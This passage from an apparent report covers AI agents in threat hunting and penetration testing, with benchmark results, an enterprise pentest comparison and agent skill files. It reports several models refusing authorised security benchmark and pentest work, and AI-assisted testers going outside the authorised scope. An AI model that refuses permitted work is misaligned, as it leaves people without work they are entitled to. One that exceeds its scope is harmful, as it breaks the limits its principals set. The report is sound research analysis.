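Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, set a task closer to hunting in the strict sense. They took recordings of 106 real attack procedures and combined them into simulated campaigns. In each episode, the agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no alerts or guiding questions. It has to write queries in SQL, a standard database language, and submit the exact times of the malicious events. To test the idea that an infected document started the attack, for example, it might use a query like this invented one:

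```
SELECT time, computer, account FROM logs
WHERE program = 'powershell.exe' AND started_by = 'winword.exe'
```

The query searches for cases where Microsoft Word started PowerShell, which ordinary documents rarely cause. If it returns nothing, the agent has ruled out one way an intruder could have got in and must think of another.

To pass, a model needs a recall of at least 50% on every ATT&CK tactic, which the researchers consider the minimum for hunting without supervision. None of the five models in their April 2026 paper passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. It reached 50% recall on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

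Kumar is also the chief executive of Simbian, a security company that published a much higher figure for the same model that month. According to its announcement, Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the "attack evidence per MITRE tactic". The two figures measure different things, and Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports both measures for Simbian's larger round of tests, which covered 11 models. The "coverage score" was 0.46, while 4.49% of the malicious events were flagged.

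An agent's average detection rate across tactics can be far higher than the share of all malicious events it finds. Suppose that an intruder's software tries 1,000 passwords and then logs on once, leaving 1,001 malicious records. An agent that flags ten of the attempts and the logon has found 11 records, or 1.1% of the total. It has found 1% of the evidence for the first tactic, guessing passwords, and 100% for the second, logging on, so its average is 50.5%. It has also found what a response team most needs to know, so the 1.1% figure can make a useful hunt look like a failure.

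Averaging across tactics can't be the whole explanation, though. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that the model scored 25% on its worst tactic. If each event belonged to one tactic and Simbian had pooled all the hunts, the share of all events could not be lower than 25%. Simbian may have averaged over separate hunts, or given credit for evidence of each step instead of each event, but its announcement does not explain the calculation. The model failed on either measure. The pass mark applies to every tactic separately, so even an average of 50% would not be enough, and the model averaged 46%.

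Simbian also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells agents for threat hunting and other security work, and it concludes from the test that models need a sophisticated scaffold, which it offers. It reports 95% accuracy for its product at customers' companies, but does not describe how it measured this or report the product's score on the same benchmark. The models in the test ran in a simple loop with a budget of 50 queries, so their scores show little about how much a better scaffold or an expert's instructions could help. The results also date from early 2026, and several stronger models have come out since.

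Agents do better when somebody tells them what to look for. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) contains 7,542 questions about attacks in a test environment in Microsoft's cloud, with 57 tables of logs. Each question is based on a graph of how pieces of evidence are connected. The agent starts with one piece and must find another that is linked to it, sometimes through several steps. The best model earned a reward of 0.606 out of a possible 1. Hunters seldom have a starting point they know matters, or a question with one right answer.

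### Is defending harder than attacking?

In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, Kumar said that models which excel at attacking "fail miserably at defense". He argued that an attacker has a clear target, while a defender has partial trails at best. Attackers also know when they have succeeded, for example when they gain full control of a machine, but a hunter who has found three malicious events cannot tell whether there are three more or three hundred. Malicious events are also so rare that nearly every record the hunter reads is harmless.

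Some evidence suggests that agents have trouble because a hunt has no clear end. In Simbian's tests, some models stopped before using all their queries because they considered the task complete. The agents in APTInvestBench often continued too long instead. When they had found only some of the recoverable actions, they typically ran 8 to 27 more queries, depending on the model, after the last one that completed the evidence for an action. Some of those queries may have been useful checks, but they established nothing new under the test's rules.

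In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer) compared the same models on attack and defence. The attack test, Cybench, has 39 hacking challenges in which the agent breaks into a system or solves a related puzzle to obtain hidden text. The defence test, version 1 of Splunk's Boss of the SOC (BOTS), has 31 questions about two intrusions, which the agent answers by searching logs. The runs below had a spending cap of $2.10 per task. The researchers also asked the models the defence questions without logs or tools, to see how many they could answer from memory or by guessing.

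| Model | Hacking challenges solved | Investigation points earned | Points earned without logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% | 14.6% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on the hacking challenges because they refused them. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and Sol refused 106. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%. Models that seldom refused were not consistently better at either attack or defence. GPT-5.5 did better at attack, Claude Opus 4.8 did better at defence, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored almost the same on both, with 86.3% and 87.1%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so small differences in score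 mean little, but the results do not fit the claim that models are good at attack and hopeless at defence.

They do fit a narrower version of Kumar's explanation. BOTS is a defence test with a clear target and a signal of success. Each question has a definite answer, and after a wrong attempt the agent loses some points but gets a hint. For 23 of the 31 questions, it also receives the answers to earlier ones. With this help, models score 80% or 90% on log searches, which suggests they can write queries and read telemetry well enough. The hard part seems to be deciding what to look for and when to stop.

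The models may also have scored highly because they saw the answers in training, since BOTS version 1 dates from 2017. GPT-5.5 earned more than half of the points without opening a log, and 62.1% when it was also given the answers to earlier questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% without logs and 19.9% with the earlier answers added, but 88.4% when it could search the logs, so most of its score must come from investigating them.

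Kassianik and colleagues also argue that extra spending helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacking agent can use the money to try again after failing, while a defending agent that has missed the important clue may only run more searches. When they let Claude Opus 4.8 spend more than $0.80 per task, its attack score rose from 55.6% to 74.4%, but its defence score rose only from 91.3% to 93.9%. However, Opus had little room to improve on defence, and GPT-5.5 gained more on defence (6.9 points) than on attack (2.6 points).

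DeepSeek v4 Flash is a better example for the argument because it had room to improve. Doubling its spending limit to $4.20 raised its defence score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made nearly 500 more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with 603 calls, about an eighth as many as DeepSeek made at the higher limit. An agent's choice of searches appears to matter more than the number it can afford.

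The results from APTInvestBench suggest that stronger models choose better. GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for three-quarters of the recoverable actions in logs where fewer than one record in 1,000 was malicious, so an agent can succeed even when attacks are rare. However, it started from three alerts, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had none in Simbian's test, and the two tests use different measures of success. To find out how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the alerts, researchers would have to give the same model the same logs with and without the alerts.

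## How does an agent carry out a security test, and how does it compare with professionals?

A penetration test, like a threat hunt, has no obvious end, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the system has. An agent has to keep working for hours, remember what it has learned and avoid reporting weaknesses that do not exist.

### Planner, helpers and checker

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, describe an agent called ARTEMIS, which has three main parts:

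1. **Supervisor.** It works through a long list of tasks drawn up from the assignment, decides what to do next and keeps notes.
2. **Helpers.** Each helper carries out one task, such as examining a particular server. A separate module writes the helper's instructions, which suggest suitable tools and help to keep it within the scope.
3. **Checker.** It rejects reports that are implausible, out of scope or duplicates, and then tries to reproduce the weakness. If it fails, it sends the report back to the supervisor. If it succeeds, it rates the severity and writes the final report.

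When a scan finds something interesting, the supervisor can assign a helper to it immediately while the others continue their work. ARTEMIS ran about three helpers at a time on average, and at most eight. One professional in the same study noted a directory server to look at later but never went back to it.

The supervisor may also treat the test as finished with hours remaining. ARTEMIS then summarises the work so far, clears the model's working text and starts a new session from the summary. A newer version of PentestGPT, another testing agent, similarly divides the work between a supervisor and an executor. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), both start every call in a fresh session, so the scaffold has to supply the information they need.

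### Ten professionals and eight agents on a live network

In 2025 Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 machines while students and staff were using it. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) identifies the network as that of Stanford's computer science department. Ten professional testers each received $2,000, an ordinary student account and a computer with the usual tools. They had four days of access and up to ten hours of working time.

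The agents worked from the same kind of computer. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated its supervisor among five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for its helpers. All of these models are from 2025. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. The table shows the top four places and every agent that found anything.

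| Place | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

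The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without a refusal, and Incalmo got stuck in its early scans.

### How the study scored a finding

Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity. Complexity combines D, the difficulty of detecting the weakness, with E, the difficulty of exploiting it, each on a scale from 1 to 10:

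- score if exploited = D + E + severity
- score if only verified = D − 0.2 × E + severity

A tester exploits a weakness by demonstrating the harm, for example by running a program on the machine, and verifies it by confirming only that the conditions for an attack are present. For severity, a critical finding earns 8 points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1.

One of ARTEMIS's critical findings was a weakness in the department's name servers, which translate the names of websites into numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send people to the wrong machine. Lin and colleagues rated it 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation:

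- if exploited = 2 + 8 + 8 = 18
- if only verified = 2 − 1.6 + 8 = 8.4

They call the deduction a soft penalty, but it takes away more than half of the points. It also produces odd comparisons. Logging in to a server-management system with its factory password scored 3 + 3 + 8 = 14, more than correctly identifying the name-server weakness and stopping there, which may be the responsible choice on a live network.

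ARTEMIS's second place does not depend much on this formula. The mixed-model version also came second on severity points alone, and third on complexity points or on the number of valid findings. But it led the professional in third place by only 5.2 points, less than the value of one typical finding.

### False reports, graphical screens and cost

The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 15 were valid. In one invalid report, ARTEMIS took the server's code for a successful request as proof that a default password had worked. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person would have seen immediately. A client has to investigate every invalid report, so the 82% valid rate of one ARTEMIS version is a drawback compared with the 100% that eight of the ten professionals achieved.

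ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the professionals found a web page through which anyone could take control of a Windows computer. ARTEMIS reached the same computer, reported minor errors in its configuration and moved on. Working from the command line did help it with an old server whose management page modern browsers would not open because the encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

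Other agents stopped far too early. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, reported that it had finished after 17 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, according to Jones, while ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. With the same model, GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. On Cybench, the set of short hacking challenges from the previous section, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%). A good scaffold seems to matter most on long jobs, but each agent ran only once on the network, so luck could explain much of the difference there.

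The study's abstract compares an agent that costs $18 an hour with a professional who costs $60. The $18 version used GPT-5, came seventh and had 55% of its reports accepted, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $60 corresponds to the average salary of an American penetration tester, so it leaves out an employer's other costs. The agents' figures also leave out the cost of the researcher who watched them throughout.

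Other conditions affect the comparison. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, which would give people more time to follow up early discoveries. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the professionals had worked on this network. If that version produced the published scores, ARTEMIS had help that the professionals did not. Several of the researchers, including Jones, work for Gray Swan, which sells AI security services.

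### Testers find different things

Together, the ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses, but none found more than 13. Most found the same two, and nearly all the others appeared in only one or two people's reports. A client who hired only the winner would have learned of about a quarter of the 49. Because so many weaknesses were in only one person's report, there are probably others that all ten missed.

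An agent that is no better than a professional can still be useful if it finds different problems. Four of the nine valid findings from the mixed-model version have no obvious counterpart in the professionals' lists. One was the name-server weakness, and another was a file server hosting malware. The other two, an unprotected lighting controller and a room-monitoring system, were of low severity.

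Lin and colleagues also examined what ARTEMIS had missed. They picked four weaknesses that people had found and had the GPT-5 version look for each again, with hints at five levels of detail and up to two hours per attempt. It found all four at least once, but found one, a database flaw behind a login page, only with the most detailed hint. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to try them. It often reported something minor on the right machine and then moved on.

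### Missing tools and poor planning

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, sorting 200 failed attempts by five earlier testing agents into two kinds.

In 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out. It lacked a tool, typed a command wrongly, misread the output or did not know enough about the technique. The researchers could fix many of these problems with ordinary engineering. When they gave one agent better documentation for its tools, its success rate on a set of web challenges rose from 27% to 38%.

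In the other 58%, the agent had working tools but planned badly:

- It forgot something it had found earlier, such as a password (18%).
- It committed too soon to one line of attack (16%).
- It kept gathering information without acting on it, or got the balance wrong in some other way (12%).
- It completed separate steps but failed to connect them (12%).

Poor planning causes a larger share of failures as tasks get longer. It caused 32% of the failures on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, and 79% on a simulated company network, where an attack takes five to ten. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports a similar problem from a review of 111 studies, in which agents lost track of passwords, open sessions and routes through the network between stages.

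Deng and colleagues blame the planning failures on agents' inability to judge how hard a path is while they are on it. Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, calculates a difficulty score for each path:

difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps remaining, relative to the other open paths, and E is the strength of the evidence so far. C is the share of the model's context window already in use, and S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the path. The agent gathers more information if the path scores above 0.6 and tries the attack if it scores below 0.3. For scores in between, the model decides which to do. The agent drops a path that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

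Suppose a path looks long (H = 0.9), with weak evidence (E = 0.4), a working text that is 30% full (C = 0.3) and few successes (S = 0.2). Its difficulty is 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.67, so the agent keeps looking. It then finds a valid password. With H at 0.2, E at 0.9, C at 0.4 and S at 0.6, the difficulty falls to 0.25 and the agent goes ahead.

On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a stolen password and never switched to another approach. PentestGPT v2 moved on after repeated failures and found a different way past the login page.

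The new agent also has a better set of tools and a database outside the model for passwords and other discoveries. To measure what each part contributed, Deng and colleagues started with a basic agent running GPT-5.2 and added the parts one at a time:

| Agent | Web challenges solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Company network machines taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
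| + tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty-based planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools produced the largest gain on the short web challenges and none on the company network. That fits the researchers' account, but the network has only five machines, so each improvement there amounts to one more machine. The researchers also added the parts in a fixed order, so the table cannot show how much planning would help an agent with poor tools.

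PentestGPT v2 also competed in a live season run by Hack The Box, a hacking competition and training company, between May and August 2025. The target machines were new, and no solutions were public. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it took control of 10 of the 13 machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It succeeded on all eight machines in the two easier categories, two of the three rated hard and neither of the two rated insane.

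The difficulty score cannot distinguish an unfamiliar problem from a hopeless one. On one practice machine, the way in was through a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service, failed three times and dropped the path, as its rules required.

### Results from newer models

Deng and colleagues argue that stronger models alone will not fix poor planning. In their tests, earlier agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro still took over at most two of the five machines on the company network. Results from December 2026 weaken this argument.

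*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. It has stronger defences than the institute's earlier networks, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The two Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Unless the institute also changed the scaffold, the stronger models must explain the difference. Breaking into such a network requires the kind of long, connected plan that earlier agents failed to carry out.

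GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The paper also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a customer using the public version would not get the same results.

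In April 2026, the institute's best result was still a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, completing an attack on a small and weakly defended network. Progress since then has been very fast, and the 2025 scores from Stanford are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But a penetration tester's client also wants a list of the network's other weaknesses, and an agent can break in by one route without finding most of them.

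### People working with agents

Competitions also allow a comparison between people working with and without AI. Anthropic reports that Claude came 30th of 161 teams in a Hack The Box contest between AI and humans in March 2025. That November, Hack The Box held a larger contest, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. In the AI teams, people directed agents and checked their work. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 of these teams with 958 human-only teams.

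The company's headline figure is a solve rate 3.2 times as high for AI-assisted teams as for the others. This figure averages the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge solved by 2% of assisted teams and 0.5% of the others counts as much as one solved by 80% and 20%. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% for assisted teams and 16% for the others, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio was about the same among the top 5% of teams on each side, where the assisted teams were also roughly four times as fast.

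Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But there were eight times as many human-only teams, so the best team was more likely to be one of them. The result is also from 2025, which makes it weak evidence about today's models.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the company's 2026 competition for business security teams had an account for an agent. These accounts earned only 4.6% of all points. Hack The Box says this does not prove that agents made the teams better, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The count may also miss people who used AI from their own accounts.

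In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided self-selection with an experiment. They paired 40 testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to test an identical simulated network. The researchers scored the results with the same severity points as the Stanford study, but left out the points for complexity.

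| | Testers with the agent | Testers without it | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
| Score | 66.0 on average | 26.8 on average | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The AI-assisted tester did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, although someone working without AI got the highest score. Assisted testers also went outside the authorised scope far more often.

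The agent alone produced more findings than the average person using it, but all its findings were on the outer part of the network. People helped it get further in. They stepped in 1,131 times, most often in the stage after a first break-in. Nearly half the time, they did so to tell the agent what to do next. The model was not among the strongest available, and the researchers chose it partly because it seldom refused such work. The Astra results suggest that a stronger agent might not have needed the help.

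As at Stanford, the testers' findings differed. The assisted group found 104 distinct weaknesses and the unassisted group 62, with 46 in common. The agent alone found another eight. Of the 16 that only unassisted testers found, ten were of high severity and one was critical. A client who relied entirely on the assisted group would have missed all 16.

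## How is an expert's practice written down for an agent?

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, testers often had to tell their agent what to do next. A skill is an attempt to write such directions down in advance, so that an agent can follow them without an expert present. Programmers began trying to put experts' practice into software about half a century ago, and found it slow to extract and hard to keep up to date.

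### From expert systems to skills

Early attempts were expert systems, programs that reason from a specialist's rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described the work of the "knowledge engineer", who acquires an expert's knowledge and puts it into a form that a program can use. Stefik and de Kleer (1983), in *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD*, described how the engineer interviewed the expert during work on sample problems and turned the explanations into if-then rules. They then gave the program test cases and corrected the rules wherever its answers differed from the expert's. Building one system generally took several person-years. *Learning Linear Causal Models* calls the difficulties of getting knowledge out of experts the "knowledge bottleneck".

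Finished systems could work well. The computer manufacturer DEC used one, XCON, to configure customers' orders. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 per working day. The system was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

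Security playbooks list steps but contain little of the reasoning behind them. ServiceNow's *Use the Threat Hunting Playbook* (2026), for example, takes a hunter through six stages in a fixed order. According to *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), incident response playbooks often run to more than 40 pages, many of them on general principles that do not help with the case at hand. Playbooks that software could execute used to depend on vendors' own formats, which made them hard to share. *On the Integration of Course of Action Playbooks* (2021) describes CACAO, an open format that different products can read. However, a common format does not make a playbook fit a particular team. *SoK* (2026), a review of incident response research, links playbooks' usability to customisation and maintenance.

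The writer of a skill can leave the model to translate much of it into specific steps. An expert system could not have used an instruction such as "compare the account with its usual hours" until somebody had turned it into rules. A language model can work out a suitable query by itself, though it may choose a different one next time.

Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December, according to an update to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard* reports that Microsoft and several makers of coding agents had already adopted it. The same skill can therefore work with agents from different companies.

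### The parts of a skill

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions in ordinary language. Other files in the folder can hold reference material or scripts. Outflank's *Red Team AI Skills* (2026) distinguishes skills from the servers that give an agent access to tools and data, and from plugins, which bundle skills and servers for easy installation.

The agent loads a skill in three stages:

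1. **Name and description.** The agent sees these for every installed skill when it starts. The description covers what the skill does and when to use it.
2. **Instructions.** If the task matches the description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends keeping this under 500 lines.
3. **References and scripts.** The agent opens or runs these only when it needs them.

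As mluwork and Dye (2026) explain in *Modular Security Expertise*, a post on Google's security forum, Google's earlier runbooks became a burden as their number grew. Loading every procedure at once was expensive and could distract the model from its task. When skills are loaded on demand, the agent relies on each skill's description to decide whether to open it, so it may never open one that is vaguely described.

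One of the skills that came out of this work covers threat hunting in general. Tessl's *hunt-threat*, an entry in a public registry, reproduces the text:

| What a skill has to settle | Google's hunt-threat skill |
|---|---|
| When it applies | Hunts that start from threat intelligence, attack techniques or anomalies |
| What to inspect first | The hypothesis, the systems and period in scope, then relevant threat reports |
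| Which queries and references to use | Sample queries for three kinds of attack, and look-ups in Google's threat intelligence |
| What needs approval | No approval step |
| How to verify the result | Compare findings with normal behaviour and look up each promising lead |
| When to stop | When leads run out or the time limit is reached |

The last row leaves much unspecified. The skill's inputs include how far back to search but not how long to keep searching, and agents in the hunting tests often stopped too early or continued too long.

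Google handles access separately, through role files that list the skills and account permissions for each kind of agent. A triage agent can only view security records, while a response agent has the administrator rights it needs to contain an attack. These permissions still limit what an agent can do if it overlooks an instruction in a skill.

Writers also have to decide how strict the instructions should be. Anthropic's guide recommends exact commands where only one sequence is safe and general directions where several approaches could work. By that standard, an agent needs exact steps for isolating a server but general directions for most of a hunt.

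Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), which draws on hundreds of internal skills, advises writers to leave out what the model already knows. It describes the most valuable part of a skill as a list of "gotchas", the mistakes agents keep making when they use it. One example is an identifier that has different names in two systems. An expert can't write the whole list in advance, because some of these mistakes only show up when an agent makes them.

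### The invented hunt as a skill

The hunt for stolen passwords at the insurance company could be written as the following skill. A second file, local-facts.md, would list the administrators' machines, the contractors' working hours, the shared computers and the finance team's busy periods.

```
---
name: hunting-finance-logons
description: Looks for stolen passwords in remote-desktop logons to the
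  finance servers outside working hours. Use for the monthly finance hunt
  or when a report describes password theft aimed at insurers.
---
FIRST
1. Check that every finance server sent logs on each of the last 30 days.
   List any gaps in the report.
2. Read local-facts.md. Ignore entries past their review date.
```

SEARCH
3. Run: event = 4624 AND logon_type = 10 AND computer = FIN-SRV-*
   AND (time before 07:00 OR time after 20:00 OR day in Sat, Sun)
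   AND date in last 30 days
4. Compare each account with its own previous 90 days.
5. Match every administrator logon to a maintenance entry for the same
   server and hour. Never clear an account as a whole.
6. Accept an innocent explanation only if it fits the account, the
   source and the hour.

APPROVAL
7. Ask the duty hunter to telephone the employee. Never use email.
8. Do not disable accounts or isolate computers.

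VERIFY
9. Cite the record behind every claim. Check that the report accounts
   for every logon from step 3.

STOP
10. If the employee denies the logon, alert incident response at once.
11. Otherwise stop when every logon has an explanation or a person to
    follow it up, or after 40 queries. List what remains unfinished.
```

Given the logs from the invented case, the agent would match the administrator's 48 logons to the maintenance calendar in step 5. Hale's logon would fail step 6, because a borrowed machine could explain why the logon came from the post-room address but not why it happened at that hour.

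The writer could not just copy what the hunter did. The hunter's query covered nights but not weekends, so it would have missed an intruder who logged on at 3 p.m. on a Saturday. The hunter also passed over the payroll contractor's 12 logons without giving a reason. Presumably the contractor works at the end of each month, but the writer has to ask, as a knowledge engineer would have done, and record the answer in local-facts.md.

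Several of the hunter's decisions about a single case also became rules for every future one:

- **Where to look.** The hunter accepted, for one hunt, that the intruder might be somewhere other than the finance servers. Repeating the same search every month makes that a permanent gap unless other skills cover the rest of the network.
- **How much to check.** A match with the maintenance calendar was enough for the hunter, and it is enough in step 5. An intruder who used the administrator's password during planned maintenance would escape notice.
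- **When to call for help.** Step 10 brings in the response team immediately, even in a case where watching the intruder for a day would reveal more.
- **How long to continue.** The hunter never counted queries. The limit of 40 is a guess, which the writer would have to adjust after watching the agent work.

The hunter still decides whether to pursue this hunt or one of the dozen other topics on the team's list, because the skill's description covers only when the skill is suitable.

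### How the collections differ

Published collections vary most in how much they leave to the model. Google's hunting skill leaves a lot to the model, while the Threat Hunter Playbook, a community project that dates from 2017, is much stricter. Its five skills plan a hunt in stages, from research through a hypothesis, data sources and analytics to a finished blueprint. The last skill, which MCP Directory reproduces as *hunt-blueprint-generation*, requires the agent to complete each step in order and forbids new research. The agent may reword the blueprint in one step but may not save it until the next, when it can no longer reword it, even for clarity. These rules suit assembling a plan, because anything the agent added at that point would lack the research behind the rest. They would work badly for the search itself, where each result can change what the hunter should look for next.

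Elastic's hunting skill contains a six-step process and query templates for four patterns, including password guessing and movement between machines, according to Patel in *One agent, the right skills*. It gives the agent only four tools. Such lists are short partly because tool descriptions take up space in the model's working text. *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* (Hopper, 2026) gives another reason, drawn from the security company SpecterOps, which had connected agents to BloodHound, its program for mapping attack routes through a network's accounts and permissions. After a year of use, a researcher there found that more tools did not automatically make the agent a better analyst, and the improved version had fewer.

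Google's runbooks also came with a scale for grading the agent's work, so that another model could act as judge. In the *Advanced Threat Hunting (Hypothesis-Driven) Runbook*, the scale has 100 points:

- scope and queries: 25
- analysis of the data: 30
- correct findings, with evidence: 15
- documentation: 15
- a diagram of the steps, a record of time and cost, and a summary: 15

Paperwork therefore earns twice as many points as correct findings. An agent could in principle reach the wrong verdict and still score 85, and the score doesn't depend on whether it stopped at the right time. The scale is useful for checking that an agent followed the procedure, but a high score is weak evidence that the hunt succeeded.

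Responsibility for upkeep also differs. The table includes the Agentic Threat Hunting Framework (ATHF), a system for recording hunts so that people and agents can consult them later.

| Collection | Contents | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps Skills | 79 skills in 26 plugin families (August 2026) | SpecterOps, with a responsible maintainer for each plugin and outside contributors |
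| Google's runbooks and skills | Skills for triage, hunting, incident response and other SOC work | The project's authors, with local changes by each team |
| Elastic Security 9.4 | Five security skills, one of them for hunting | Elastic, as part of its product |
| Threat Hunter Playbook | Five skills for planning a hunt | A volunteer community |
| ATHF | Templates, example hunts and software to manage them | Each team, in its own copy |

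SpecterOps has the most detailed maintenance rules. A new plugin stays in "incubation" until it has useful content and somebody responsible for it. Three of the 26 plugins were in incubation in August. A model may help draft a skill, but a person who understands the subject must review and own it. Each skill should list its requirements, such as passwords, a particular operating system or a person's approval. Automated checks look for broken references, exposed secrets and out-of-date generated files. Hopper expects the team to correct, split, merge and occasionally retire skills as tools and attack methods change.

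These rules were new in September 2026, so there is little record of how well they work. The automated checks can find a dead reference but not a technique that defenders have since learned to detect. Finding those techniques requires someone to reread skills that haven't changed, and Hopper gives no timetable for this. Upkeep can easily lapse, as it did with the Threat Hunter Playbook, which in April 2025 had gone nearly 14 months without an update, according to Ecosyste.ms' *threathunter-playbook*. The project has since added its skills.

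### Procedure, local facts and past cases

Nebulock's *The Agentic Threat Hunting Framework* describes how ATHF keeps three kinds of knowledge in separate files: how to hunt, what the organisation's systems are like, and what earlier hunts found. Separating them is useful in any such collection, because the three go out of date for different reasons.

Procedure is the easiest to share because looking for one account's unusual logons works in much the same way at an insurer and at a university. The security company Trail of Bits has written 201 skills and more than 414 reference files, according to Guido's *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, although some are for sales and other office work. Procedures need revision when attackers' methods, log formats or tools change, and when the model does. Anthropic advises testing a skill with every model that will use it, because a weaker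 model may need details that hinder a stronger one. A team that upgrades its model should therefore retest its skills even if nothing else has changed, which requires a set of saved cases with known answers.

An outside author cannot supply local facts. Google's skill includes a sample query for finding attackers who misuse a computer's built-in tools. The query excludes anyone on a list called `@authorized_admins`, which each organisation has to provide. If an administrator leaves and the name stays on the list, the query will ignore everything an intruder does with the old account. Even if the list is up to date, the query will ignore an intruder who has stolen a current administrator's password. The skill for the finance servers avoids this by checking each administrator logon separately, but this takes more work.

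An agent can look up some local facts in a staff directory each time, which is safer than reading a copy. Others are unwritten, such as the university analysts' knowledge that students often set up Cloudflare tunnels. Somebody has to write these down, put a name and a review date on each, and delete those that are no longer true. Anthropic suggests keeping a skill's local settings in a separate file and having the agent ask the user for any that are missing. A separate file also lets a team update the procedure without overwriting what it knows about its own network.

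ATHF was built mainly for past cases. Marrone, who created it, argues that early attempts to use AI in hunting often failed because notes were scattered and models had nothing reliable to work from. The framework records every hunt under four headings, and Nebulock illustrates them with a hunt for Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers:

- **Learn:** the background, in this case that such programs use Apple's scripting language to collect files.
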